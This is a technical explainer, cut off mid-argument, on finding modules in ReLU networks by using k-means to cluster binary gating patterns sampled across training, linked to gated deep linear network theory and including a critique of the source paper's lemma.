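# Finding emerging modules by clustering hidden-unit activations sampled across training

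## Background: units as switches, pathways, and k-means

Clustering hidden-unit activations across training is a way to find groups of units in a neural network that work together. An ordinary feed-forward network passes its input through one or more hidden layers of simple computing elements, called units, to produce an output. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units (the weights) until the outputs match a set of examples. Nobody assigns jobs to the hidden units, so anyone who wants to understand the trained network has to work out which of them belong together. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) proposed doing this by recording which inputs switch each unit on, at many moments of training and over several training runs, and grouping the records with k-means, a standard clustering procedure. They call the algorithm preliminary. It applies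 to networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common kind of unit that has an on state and an off state.

### The unit as a switch and a sum

A hidden unit multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. For unit $j$ and an input $x$ with $K$ features, the input sum is

$$\bar h_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} W_{jk}\,x_k .$$

A ReLU passes this sum on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, which is the rule $\max(0, \bar h_j)$. The same rule is also a product:

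$$\max(0, \bar h_j) = \text{step}(\bar h_j)\cdot \bar h_j ,$$

where the step function equals 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise. The first factor is the gate. The second is a plain linear sum. Once the gates for some input are known, everything else the network does to that input is multiplication and addition, so all of its nonlinearity lies in which gates are open for which inputs.

In a ReLU unit, the same weights determine when the unit is on and what it then passes forward. These two roles are still partly separable, because doubling all of a unit's weights doubles its sum but doesn't change its gate on any input. The gates therefore carry information about the direction of the weights but not their size.

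Suppose each input combines one of two items with one of two contexts. A context might be the kind of question someone is asking about the item. Jarvis and colleagues use the four possible inputs as the simplest case in one of their proofs. Each input is a list of four numbers, for item 1, item 2, context 1 and context 2, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. A unit with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and −0.9 has an input sum of 0.8 for item 1 in context 1, so its gate is open. For the same item in context 2, the sum is −0.7, so the gate is shut. The table gives the gates of five made-up units.

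| Unit | Weights | Item 1, context 1 | Item 2, context 1 | Item 1, context 2 | Item 2, context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| U2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, −0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| U3 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3, −0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| U4 | 0.3, 0.5, −0.8, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| U5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Gating patterns and activation patterns

Each row of this table is a gating pattern, which is one unit's on/off values over all the inputs. Each column is an activation pattern, which is the on/off values of all the units for one input. The names are easy to mix up, but the two lead to different analyses. Clustering the rows groups units, and here it would put U1 with U5, put U2 with U3, and leave U4 alone. Clustering the columns groups inputs, and here it would put the first two together and the last two together. That recovers the two contexts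 but doesn't directly show how the units divide.

In a table with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input, much of the mathematical work on ReLU networks concerns the columns. *CantorNet* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and Moser, 2024) defines the activation pattern over all hidden units in all layers and notes that each pattern corresponds to one linear region, a part of the input space on which the network behaves as a single linear function plus a constant. The smallest network in its family has five hidden units, which divide the range from 0 to 1 into thirds. The activation patterns for the left, middle and right thirds are 10111, 00101 and 01111. When these patterns are the columns, the rows show how each unit behaves across the thirds. The fourth row is 1, 0, 1, so the fourth unit is on in the outer thirds and off in the middle. The third and fifth units are on throughout,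 so they share a gating pattern.

Both readings discard the size of the response. U2 and U3 have identical rows, but within context 1 the sum of U2 is larger for item 2 (1.0) than for item 1 (0.8), while the sum of U3 is larger for item 1 (0.9) than for item 2 (0.4). Units that share a gating pattern can therefore carry quite different signals while they are on. This loss would be serious for some purposes, but whether it is serious here depends on what a group of units with common gates is supposed to be. A simpler class of network provides the answer.

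### Gated deep linear networks

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, introduced the gated deep linear network (GDLN) as a model of learning that stays open to exact analysis while still computing nonlinear functions. Its parts are all linear. The nonlinearity comes from gates that switch parts on or off for each input. In the simplest case, a single layer fed directly by the input, the activity is

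$$h = g\,W x ,$$

where $W$ is the matrix of weights and $g$ is 1 or 0. The general equation adds up the contributions of all the layers that feed into a given one, and allows a gate on each connection as well as on each layer. A pathway is a linear part of the network that is on for a fixed subset of the inputs. With one hidden layer per pathway, the whole network computes

$$\hat y = \sum_p g_p(x)\, W_p^{\text{out}}\, W_p^{\text{in}}\, x .$$

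A GDLN resembles a ReLU network whose units come in bundles, closely enough that Jarvis and colleagues build an exact equivalence between the two. One large difference is that a ReLU network's gates follow from its weights and may shift as the weights change, while a GDLN's gates are supplied with each training example, alongside the input and target output. The designer of a GDLN can therefore use gating rules that no ReLU unit could carry out, such as ones that depend on earlier examples.

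Because the gates are fixed in advance, each pathway has its own effective dataset, the part of the data on which it is on. Under gradient descent on squared error, two kinds of summary statistic drive the learning of pathway $p$:

$$\Sigma^{yx}(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_p^i\, y^i x^{i\top}, \qquad \Sigma^{x}(j,p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_j^i\, g_p^i\, x^i x^{i\top}.$$

The first measures how inputs and targets go together, counting only the examples for which pathway $p$ is on. An example with $g_p^i = 0$ adds nothing. The second measures how the inputs vary over the examples for which pathways $j$ and $p$ are both on. The error that drives learning in $p$ is

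$$\Sigma^{yx}(p) - \sum_j W_j\, \Sigma^{x}(j,p),$$

where $W_j$ is the product of the weights along pathway $j$ and the sum runs over all pathways with the same output, $p$ included. So a pathway learns only from the inputs for which it is on, and on those inputs it learns whatever the other active pathways have not yet supplied. According to *The Neural Race Reduction*, the gates enter the learning equations through these statistics and nowhere else.

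The exclusive-or problem (XOR) illustrates the effect. Each input is a pair of numbers, each −1 or +1, and the target is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Over all four examples, $\Sigma^{yx}$ is zero because the products of input and target cancel, so a linear network has nothing to learn. If a pathway is on only when the second number is −1, the target equals the first number on those two examples, $\Sigma^{yx}$ is (½, 0), and a linear pathway can learn the rule. A second pathway, on for the other two examples, learns the opposite rule, and together they solve the problem. *The Neural Race Reduction* uses four pathways instead, each on for a single example. The predicted learning curve lay close to those of ten simulated ReLU networks with 128 hidden units, and the simulated units fell into four functional types.

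This resolves the worry about U2 and U3. A pathway contains a matrix of weights, so its units can respond with different strengths, but they all learn from the same subset of the data. Grouping units by gating pattern therefore groups them by this subset, their effective dataset.

Saxe and his co-authors took the gates as given and said their analysis offered no mechanism for selecting them at that stage. Clustering the gating patterns of a real ReLU network is a way to select the gates from observation.

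### What "module" means

Here, a module is a group of units in a trained network that share a gating pattern and so act like one pathway. The field has no standard definition of the word, and results about one kind of module may not apply to another.

The oldest alternative groups units by the connections between them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper et al., 2021) treats the network as a graph whose edge weights are the absolute values of the network's weights, and looks for groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. For each group, it divides the total weight of the connections that leave the group by the total connection weight of its members, then adds up these fractions. A low score means the network divides cleanly. The score can be computed without data, whereas gating patterns depend on a chosen set of inputs.

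Wiring does not reliably predict function, at least in small networks. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two densely connected groups of 25 units, gave each group its own image of a digit, and varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the groups. The standard index of structural modularity for this design is $(1-p)/(2(1+p))$, which cannot exceed 0.5. Specialisation was still weak at index values above 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections were present, and rose sharply only near the maximum.

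Other researchers define modules by how removing parts of a network affects its performance. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, count a group of units as important if removing it hurts performance more than removing random groups of the same size from the same layer. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, work with single weights instead of units. They trained one network on five arithmetic rules, silenced each weight to score its effect on each rule, and kept roughly the top quarter of the weights for a given rule. The remaining subnetwork had to perform that rule well and the others worse. This test is demanding, but unlike clustering gating patterns, it requires a list of the subtasks beforehand.

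*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) argues that it is unclear whether modules defined by activation statistics or connectivity match a functional decomposition of the network, an objection that applies directly to gating patterns. The best evidence for this concern comes from Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They trained 249 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and clustered the hidden units by eight measures of similarity. Four "upstream" measures were based on how units respond to inputs, and four "downstream" measures were based on how units affect the output or the loss. Clusters agreed well within each family but poorly across the two. This gap was only slightly smaller in trained networks than in networks with random weights.

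A gating pattern is an upstream property because it describes how a unit responds to inputs. Lange and colleagues used graded responses and derivatives, not on/off values, so their numbers do not transfer directly. Still, we should expect by default that two units with the same gates may affect the output differently. Testing whether a cluster of such units matters to the computation requires an experiment that intervenes on the network.

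### k-means

The clustering step itself is generic. Given $M$ rows $r_1, \dots, r_M$ and a chosen number of clusters $k$, k-means looks for $k$ centroids $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that make the total squared distance from each row to its nearest centroid as small as possible:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \min_{m}\, \lVert r_i - c_m \rVert^2 .$$

The squared distance between two rows of zeros and ones is the number of inputs on which they differ. A centroid is the mean of the rows in its cluster, so each entry is the share of those rows that have a one for that input.

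The procedure starts from $k$ provisional centroids, often $k$ rows picked at random, and alternates between two steps:

1. Assign every row to its nearest centroid.
2. Move every centroid to the mean of the rows now assigned to it.

K-means stops when no row changes cluster. Neither step can increase $J$. The first step moves a row only to a centroid that is at least as near as its current one. The second moves each centroid to the mean of its rows, which is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. Since there are finitely many ways to divide the rows, the process must end, given a consistent rule for ties. Neither step can improve the final division, but it may not be the best possible one.

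The five units in the table show that the result of k-means can depend on the starting centers. With $k = 2$ and centers starting at the rows of U1 and U2, U4 joins U1 and U5 because it disagrees with U1 on two inputs and with U2 on four. The procedure settles with U2 and U3 in the other cluster and $J = 4/3$. If the centers start at U1 and U4 instead, U2 and U3 join U1 and U5, leaving U4 by itself. This division is also stable, with $J = 2$.

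The usual remedy is to run the procedure many times from random starts and keep the result with the lowest $J$. The number of runs needed depends on the data. Filan and colleagues, whose method also has a k-means step, used the default of 10 starts for most networks and 100 for large image classifiers, where the clustering was less stable.

More restarts do not help choose $k$, which the user must fix beforehand. The lowest achievable $J$ never rises as $k$ grows, and it reaches zero once there are as many centroids as distinct rows (three, in the table), so minimising $J$ cannot by itself determine the number of clusters. k-means will also return $k$ clusters for any table with at least $k$ distinct rows, even if the entries are random.

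## The algorithm, step by step

A GDLN can copy any ReLU network exactly if each GDLN unit takes its gate from the matching ReLU unit. But a copy of a network with 700 hidden units may need hundreds of different gates and is no easier to understand than the original. Jarvis and colleagues therefore want as few distinct gating patterns as possible. Their Algorithm 1 searches for these patterns in a table of gates recorded while ReLU networks are trained.

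### Building the table

The user supplies a dataset of $N$ inputs with their target outputs, and chooses the number of hidden units $H$, the number of training runs, the number of epochs per run and the number of clusters $k$. An epoch here is one gradient descent update on the whole dataset. The algorithm then goes as follows:

1. Draw all the weights of a network with one hidden layer at random from a normal distribution around zero with a very small spread. The network has no biases (constants added to the input sums).
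2. Train the network by gradient descent.
3. At every hundredth epoch, compute the response of every unit to every input, and replace each positive response with 1. Zeros stay as they are. This is a snapshot, with $H$ rows and $N$ columns.
4. Stack the snapshot underneath the earlier ones.
5. Start again with new random weights, adding to the same table, until all the runs are done.
6. Run k-means on the rows and return the $k$ centroids as candidate gates for a GDLN.

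If the runs produce $C$ snapshots altogether, the table has $C \times H$ rows and $N$ columns. K-means treats each row as a separate unit, even when many rows come from the same unit at different times.

For their tasks with several contexts, Jarvis and colleagues used 700 hidden units, an initial weight scale of $10^{-7}$ and 8,000 epochs with a step size of 0.001. One run with these settings gives 80 snapshots and 56,000 rows. The table is narrow because eight items in three contexts give only 24 inputs. Jarvis and colleagues do not report how many runs they pooled for the clustering.

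The small initial weights matter because a unit's gates depend on the direction of its weights. When the initial weights are large, a network can often fit its data while barely changing their direction, so its final gates are mostly set by the random initialization, which researchers call the lazy regime. When a unit's weights start near $10^{-7}$ and grow to a useful size, nearly all of their final value comes from the gradient updates, so its gates can reflect the data. The earliest snapshots are an exception. The first is taken after a single update, when the gates are still close to random, and its rows are still included in the table.

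### A six-row example

This made-up example has three new units and two snapshots from one run. It uses the same four inputs as the earlier table of five units: (1,0,1,0), (0,1,1,0), (1,0,0,1) and (0,1,0,1).

| Row | Weights | Item 1, context 1 | Item 2, context 1 | Item 1, context 2 | Item 2, context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, early | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
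| C, early | 0.1, 0.2, −0.4, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, late | 3, −1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, late | 2, 1, 3, −5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, late | 1, 2, −4, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Here $C = 2$, $H = 3$ and $N = 4$, so the table has six rows and four columns of gates. K-means receives only the gates, and the weights are included to show where the gates come from. Early in training, unit A has input sums of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1, so it is on for three of the four inputs. By the late snapshot, its weight for context 2 has become positive, and all four sums are above zero. The weights of units B and C have grown tenfold without changing direction, so their gates are unchanged.

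With $k = 3$, the best division puts the two rows of A together, the two rows of B together and the two rows of C together. The centroids are

$$(1, 1, 1, 0.5), \quad (1, 1, 0, 0), \quad (0, 0, 1, 1).$$

The last two gate one pathway that is on only in context 1 and another that is on only in context 2. The first is close to a common pathway, but it has an entry of 0.5 because A was off for the last input in one of its two rows. A GDLN needs a gate of 0 or 1 there, and Algorithm 1 has no rule for choosing between them.

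As with the five units, k-means can converge to a worse division. If it groups the early row of A with the rows of B, the centroid of that cluster is $(1, 1, \tfrac{1}{3}, 0)$ and $J$ is $\tfrac{2}{3}$ instead of 0.5.

### Why the responses become zeros and ones

Weights that start near $10^{-7}$ have to grow enormously before the network produces useful outputs. If k-means worked on the raw responses, this growth would dominate the distances, and the clusters would tend to separate early rows from late ones. For example, unit B responds to the four inputs with (0.5, 0.4, 0, 0) early and (5, 4, 0, 0) late, a squared distance of about 33. Unit C is on for the opposite inputs, but its early responses, (0, 0, 0.3, 0.4), are at a squared distance of only 0.66 from early B, about one-fiftieth as large. After thresholding, early B is at squared distance 0 from late B and 4 from C.

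Once the rows contain only zeros and ones, k-means compares units by the number of inputs on which they disagree, known as the Hamming distance. In a dataset with eight items in each of three contexts, a unit that is on everywhere disagrees with a unit that is on in two contexts on eight inputs. Two units that are on in different pairs of contexts disagree on sixteen. A unit that departs from its group's pattern on only one or two inputs is therefore still close enough to be grouped with it. This is an advantage over tallying identical rows, which would count every small departure as a new pattern.

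The count also depends on the dataset. Jarvis and colleagues present every item once in each context, so each context has equal weight. If one context had a hundred inputs and another had eight, the clusters would mostly reflect how units behave in the larger one. Copying an input ten times would have a similar effect, even though the copies add no information about when units are on.

Dividing each row of raw responses by its length would also remove the growth, but it would keep the relative sizes of a unit's responses. Units that share their gates but favour different items, like U2 and U3 in the earlier table, could then end up in different clusters. Thresholding is the better choice because the purpose is to find the gates.

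The split into gate and size also applies beyond ReLU units. *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes a unit's output as a sign times a magnitude for any activation function that preserves the sign of the input sum, including the smooth functions SiLU, GELU and tanh. For ReLU, this sign is the gate, with +1 for on and −1 for off. The paper also uses a Hamming distance, but it compares two inputs across all the units of a layer (the columns of a snapshot), while Algorithm 1 compares rows. Someone could in principle build the same table for a GELU network by thresholding its input sums, but the link to pathways would be weaker because a GELU unit with a negative sum still passes a small signal forward.

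### Why the snapshots span the whole of training

According to Jarvis and colleagues, sampling throughout training makes it easier to detect structures as they emerge, such as the common pathway, which forms early. In their networks with two hidden layers, the common pathway formed around epoch 500 and the contextual pathways only around epoch 12,000. Snapshots every 100 epochs would record the period in between more than a hundred times. A single snapshot at the end would show the patterns that survived, but not which came first or which disappeared.

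Including early snapshots can also blur the clusters. In the six-row table, the late snapshot alone contains only three patterns, 1111, 1100 and 0011, and k-means would return them without any fractions. The early row of A causes the blurred entry. Such a row is useful if it reflects a real stage of learning, but not if it only captures a unit partway through a change.

Spacing snapshots equally in time also gives long-lasting patterns more rows. Suppose the run in the example had ten snapshots, and A switched from 1110 to 1111 after the first. The entry of 0.5 would become 0.9, and rounding would give a gate that is open for every input. If A switched just before the last snapshot instead, the entry would be 0.1 and rounding would give 1110, even though the unit goes through the same two patterns.

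The choice of 100 epochs is arbitrary. When steps are small, gradient descent's progress per epoch is roughly proportional to the step size, so 100 epochs at 0.001 cover about as much learning as ten at 0.01. To capture brief stages better, a user could take a snapshot each time the loss fell by a fixed amount, which would give short periods of rapid learning more rows.

Another option is to put the snapshots of each run side by side, so that each row holds one unit's whole history. Clustering would then group units that changed in the same way, and the centroids would be gates that vary over time. Jarvis and colleagues allow such gates in their general definition of a ReLN, but Algorithm 1 returns one fixed pattern per cluster. They acknowledge that the method needs each cluster's gates to stay consistent throughout training. Side-by-side histories would remove this requirement, but they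 would require runs to learn at similar speeds, because two runs that learned the same thing at different speeds would look different.

### Why the training is repeated

Jarvis and colleagues repeat the training to reduce the influence of symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's outputs unchanged. Such symmetries are common. In the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao (2025) notes that many weight settings can give the same function in networks with more weights than they need.

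The simplest case is permutation. Swapping two hidden units together with all their connections does not change what the network computes, so a layer of 700 units has 700! equivalent orderings. In the table, a permutation only shuffles the rows within a snapshot, and $J$ does not depend on row order, so permutation would do no harm even with a single run. Because of permutation, unit 17 in one run has no particular relation to unit 17 in another. Stacking is a sensible way to combine runs because k-means on the stacked rows works without matching units across runs. Only the columns have to agree, with the same inputs in the same order in every snapshot.

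Neuron splitting changes the table more. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) show how a wide network can imitate a narrower one by replacing a unit with several copies. Each copy keeps the original's incoming weights, and the copies' outgoing weights add up to the original's. For example, a unit with an outgoing weight of 1 can become two copies with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, or 3 and −2. The network's outputs stay the same, but the unit's pattern now fills two rows in each snapshot, so it has more weight in any centroid it shares with other patterns. If the outgoing weights of a group of copies add up to zero, the group contributes nothing to the output, but its members, which the paper calls zero-type neurons, still add rows to the table.

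Training from random weights should produce near copies of units more often than exact ones. Şimşek and colleagues prove that units that start out different never become identical in finite time under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof assumes a smooth loss, which ReLU networks do not strictly have. Thresholding handles near copies well, because two units with almost the same weights have the same gates except on inputs where their sums are close to zero.

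The number of near copies of a pattern in a run depends partly on the initial weights, and pooling runs averages out this variation. Pooling does not correct a consistent imbalance. If most units have the same pattern in every run, that pattern will dominate the table however many runs are pooled. It's also unclear how much the number of copies varied between runs in the networks that Jarvis and colleagues clustered. They saw differences between the loss curves of separate runs only after they added a second hidden layer, and a single run with 700 units already includes many starting directions. I expect pooling to matter more in narrow networks.

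*Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) gives some support for pooling units from several runs. Its method, which is similar to Algorithm 1, is designed to recover the weights of an unknown "teacher" network from its outputs. It trains several wider "student" networks to imitate the teacher, pools their hidden units and clusters them by their incoming weights. Units that match a teacher unit recur across students, while the weight vectors of surplus units point in arbitrary directions. The method discards clusters that are too small relative to the number of students, or whose members' weight vectors are not aligned.

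With students four times as wide as the teacher, this procedure correctly recovered 118 of 150 small artificial teachers with a smooth activation function. Results were more mixed for ReLU teachers with 64 hidden units, where the reconstructed layer was 1.12 times the true size on handwritten digits and 1.92 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Pooling can therefore separate recurring units from surplus ones, but these students all copied the same teacher, and Algorithm 1 has no such reference. It also has no minimum cluster size, so every surplus unit ends up in some cluster and affects its centroid.

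Martinelli and colleagues describe another symmetry that is more awkward for gating patterns. For any input sum $z$,

$$\max(0, z) = z + \max(0, -z).$$

A unit can therefore be replaced by its opposite, which is on exactly where the original was off, as long as other units supply the linear term $z$. Late unit B in the example has outputs of 5, 4, 0 and 0. Its opposite has weights (−2, −1, −3, 5) and outputs of 0, 0, 3 and 4. Adding a unit with weights (3, 3, 4, 1) and subtracting one with weights (1, 2, 1, 6), both of which are on for all four inputs, brings the total back to 5, 4, 0 and 0. This replaces one row of 1100 with one row of 0011 and two rows of 1111, without changing the output on these inputs.

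A network's outputs at one moment therefore do not determine its gating patterns. If some runs settled on one set of patterns and some on another, the pooled table would contain both. Repetition across runs can show which patterns training tends to produce, but not that the task requires them.

### What the table leaves out

Thresholding removes the size of every response, and the table leaves out the outgoing weights. This loss is less of a problem for the intended use because the GDLN that receives the gates learns its own weights from scratch. A pathway only needs enough units to learn its mapping, and Jarvis and colleagues gave each one 100 units regardless of how many rows were in the matching cluster.

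Someone who wants to interpret the original network loses more, because a unit whose weights never grew beyond $10^{-7}$ still has a row of gates and counts as much in the clustering as a unit that drives the output. A cluster may also contain units whose outgoing weights cancel. The number of rows in a cluster is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

Units that are off for every input are an extreme case. In training on the full dataset, such a unit receives no gradient, because its output and the derivative of its activation function are always zero. Its weights therefore don't change, and it adds a row of zeros to every later snapshot. These rows can take up a centroid of their own or lower the entries of another one. Algorithm 1 does not remove them, although a user easily could.

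The table also doesn't record which unit, run or epoch each row came from. A unit that keeps the same gates through all 80 snapshots of a run contributes 80 identical rows, which k-means treats the same as identical rows from 80 different units. A large cluster might come from many units across all the runs, or from a few units that settled early in one run. Keeping a separate list of the unit, run and epoch for each row would add almost no overhead. After clustering, the user could count the runs represented in each cluster and plot when its rows first appear.

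## Theory: why units should share a few gating patterns

Clustering gating patterns is worthwhile only if a trained network has few of them. The definition of a ReLU network doesn't guarantee this, but the way gradient descent trains units that start with small weights gives us reason to expect it.

### What an exact copy explains

Jarvis and colleagues define a rectified linear network (ReLN) as a GDLN whose gates $G^*$ satisfy

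$$\text{GDLN}\big(W(t), G^*(x^i), x^i\big) = \text{ReLU}\big(\overline W(t), x^i\big)$$

for every input $x^i$ in the dataset and every time $t$ in training. Here $W$ and $\overline W$ are the weights of the two networks.

Every ReLU network has at least one ReLN, the unit-by-unit copy from the previous section. If the copy starts with the same weights and always takes its gates from the ReLU network, the two networks give the same outputs. They also receive the same weight updates, because the derivative of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, the same values as the gate. Their weights and outputs therefore stay equal throughout training. The argument holds for any number of hidden layers, but the copy needs new gates whenever a unit in the original switches on or off for some input.

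A ReLN is useful if a few fixed gating patterns are enough, because each pathway is then a linear network with a predictable learning curve. So we need to support the claim that units settle on a few patterns and keep them.

### Why some pathways learn faster

A linear pathway with one hidden layer learns a set of separate associations, each linking one direction in the inputs to one direction in the outputs. The singular value decomposition of $\Sigma^{yx}(p)$ identifies them. Each association has a singular value $s$, which measures how strongly input and target go together along it. Let $d$ be the variance of the inputs along the same direction. If both layers start with small weights of about equal size, the learned strength $a$ of the association follows

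$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a\,d),$$

where $\tau$ is a constant set by the learning rate. At first $a$ is tiny, so the second term hardly matters and $a$ grows exponentially at rate $2s/\tau$. It later levels off at $s/d$. The time this takes from a starting value $a_0$ is roughly $(\tau/2s)\ln(1/a_0)$, so doubling $s$ halves the wait. The input variance mainly affects the final value.

The equation assumes that the correlations among the inputs share their directions with $\Sigma^{yx}$, and that the weights have already aligned with those directions. Jarvis and colleagues regard the second assumption as equivalent to assuming that the network succeeds in learning features.

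Because the growth is exponential, a modest lead can become a large one. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove this for linear networks. When the weights along the strongest association reach an ordinary size, those along the next strongest are still about $\epsilon^{\,1 - s_2/s_1}$, where $\epsilon$ is the initial scale. Suppose $s_2$ is 80% of $s_1$. Ignoring constants, the weights along the second association are then about 0.04 if $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$, but about 0.63 if $\epsilon = 0.1$. With small initial weights, the network can therefore learn the strongest association before the weights along the others have grown much.

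*The Neural Race Reduction* calls this competition a neural race. Pathways with the same outputs reduce the same error, and whichever learns first leaves less error for the rest to reduce. Sharing can also make a pathway learn faster. In a routing task with $M$ kinds of input and $M$ kinds of output, a hidden layer can serve any number $P$ of the $M^2$ combinations. The growth equation for its weights contains the factor $P/M^2$. With $M = 10$, this factor is 100 times larger for a layer that serves every combination than for a layer that serves one.

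In a network with one hidden layer, each weight belongs to a single pathway, so this multiplication doesn't happen. Being on for more examples can still help a pathway, because each example adds a term to $\Sigma^{yx}$, but the terms may cancel, as they do for XOR when a pathway is on for every example.

### The exclusive-or race

Jarvis and colleagues add a third number to the XOR inputs, equal to $+\Delta$ when the target is +1 and $-\Delta$ when it is −1. The inputs $(1,-1,\Delta)$ and $(-1,1,\Delta)$ have target +1, and $(1,1,-\Delta)$ and $(-1,-1,-\Delta)$ have target −1. For any $\Delta$ above zero, a linear rule can solve the task using only the third number, which differs by $2\Delta$ between the classes. At $\Delta = 0$ the task is ordinary XOR.

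They compare two GDLNs. One has a pathway for the two positive examples and another for the two negative ones. For the positive pathway,

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \tfrac14\big[(1,-1,\Delta) + (-1,1,\Delta)\big] = \big(0,\,0,\,\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\big).$$

The singular value of a single row is its length, here $\Delta/2$. The other GDLN has a separate pathway for each example, with $\Sigma^{yx} = \tfrac14(1,-1,\Delta)$ for the first positive one. Its length is $\sqrt{1/8 + \Delta^2/16}$. The two learn equally fast when

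$$\frac{\Delta^2}{4} = \frac18 + \frac{\Delta^2}{16}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82 .$$

Below this value the GDLN with a pathway per example is faster, and above it the GDLN with a pathway per class is faster. Jarvis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 128 hidden units at various values of $\Delta$, and the loss curves closely followed those of the faster GDLN. So for small positive gaps, a ReLU network learns a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would be enough.

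The crossover is approximate because its derivation assumes learning time is proportional to $1/s$ and ignores a logarithmic factor. It does not depend on the input variance, so an error in the paper's appendix does not affect it. The appendix gives the variance for the single-example pathways as $1/8 + \Delta^2/16$, which would lead to a final loss of −1.5, but a squared error can't be negative. The correct variance is $(2+\Delta^2)/4$.

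These two GDLNs do not exhaust the possible gates, and some of the alternatives have larger singular values.

| The gate is open for | Singular value | Value at Δ = 0.5 | Can a ReLU unit keep this gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four examples | $\Delta$ | 0.50 | No |
| Two examples with the same second number | $\tfrac12\sqrt{1+\Delta^2}$ | 0.56 | No |
| Two examples with the same target | $\Delta/2$ | 0.25 | Yes, if Δ > 0 |
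| One example | $\tfrac14\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}$ | 0.38 | Yes, if 0 < Δ < √2 |

A pathway that is on for all four examples would learn twice as fast as the class pathways. But the four inputs add up to zero, so the input sums of a unit without a bias also add up to zero across the examples and can't all be positive.

A ReLU unit can start with the gate in the second row but can't keep it. A unit with weights (0, −1, 0) is on for exactly the two examples whose second number is −1. Training then turns its weights towards $(1, 0, \Delta)$ or the opposite direction, and a unit that points either way is on for one of those examples and off for the other. A GDLN can keep this gate, as in the two-pathway solution to XOR in the Background section.

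Including every conceivable gate in the race would therefore predict the wrong winner, because the race is only among gates that a unit can form and that survive its own learning.

### Which gates a unit can form

In the contextual task of Jarvis and colleagues, each input combines an item with a context. Their Lemma 4.1 is meant to limit the possible gating patterns for this task. According to the lemma, every hidden unit's gate either depends only on the context or is open for a single input.

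The proof uses two items and two contexts, which are the four columns of the earlier tables. Suppose a unit has the gating pattern 0110, so it is on for item 2 in context 1 and for item 1 in context 2, and off otherwise. Let its weights be $a$ and $b$ for the items and $c$ and $d$ for the contexts. Then

$$b + c > 0, \quad a + d > 0, \quad a + c \le 0, \quad b + d \le 0 .$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $a+b+c+d > 0$, but adding the last two gives $a+b+c+d \le 0$, so no unit has this pattern. The same reasoning excludes 1001.

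This part of the proof is sound, but it excludes only two of the sixteen patterns. The proof's conclusion that every unit must gate consistently by item or by context does not follow. The pattern 1110 depends on both item and context, and is neither a context gate nor a gate for a single input. Unit A has this pattern in its early row in the six-row example.

A looser reading of the lemma is only that pathways of the permitted kinds can together reproduce what the unit computes. This reading does cover 1110, since one pathway can be on for every input and a second can be on for just the fourth, where it cancels the unwanted output. But pathways that are each on for a single input can together reproduce any function on the dataset, so the looser claim excludes nothing. The substitute pathways would also have different effective datasets from the original unit and would learn differently.

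The proof also has a gap where it dismisses gates that depend only on the item. Jarvis and colleagues argue that units with such gates can't produce outputs that change with the context in the required way. That would be true if the units didn't receive the context as an input, but hidden units do. For example, units with weights (2, −5, 1, −1) and (2, −5, −1, 1) are both on for item 1 and off for item 2. Their responses to item 1 are 3 and 1 in context 1, and 1 and 3 in context 2, so half the difference between them is +1 in one context and −1 in the other. Two similar units for item 2, with the signs of their outgoing weights reversed, complete an XOR between item and context. Item gates are therefore possible, though they may well lose the race in a larger task, where each covers few inputs.

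What the argument does establish is a nesting rule. A unit is on when its weight for the item plus its weight for the context is positive. If context 1 has a larger weight than context 2, the unit must be on in context 1 for every item that switches it on in context 2, and perhaps for others. Among the patterns on 24 inputs, from eight items in three contexts, the number that obey this rule is

$$6\cdot 4^8 - 6\cdot 3^8 + 2^8 = 354{,}106 .$$

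There are about 16.8 million patterns of 24 zeros and ones, so the rule removes 98% of them. The remaining 2% still allow a one-layer ReLU network to produce hundreds of distinct patterns on this task, so if it ends up with four, the reduction comes from training. The lemma as stated would leave only 32 patterns: eight context gates, including always on and always off, and 24 gates for single inputs.

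### Whether the winning gates are unique

According to Proposition 4.2, only one set of gates reproduces the ReLU network's loss curve on the contextual task with three contexts, apart from symmetries such as reordering units, and this set learns faster than any alternative. It consists of one common pathway and three contextual pathways, and each contextual pathway is on in two of the three contexts.

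Jarvis and colleagues argue by elimination:

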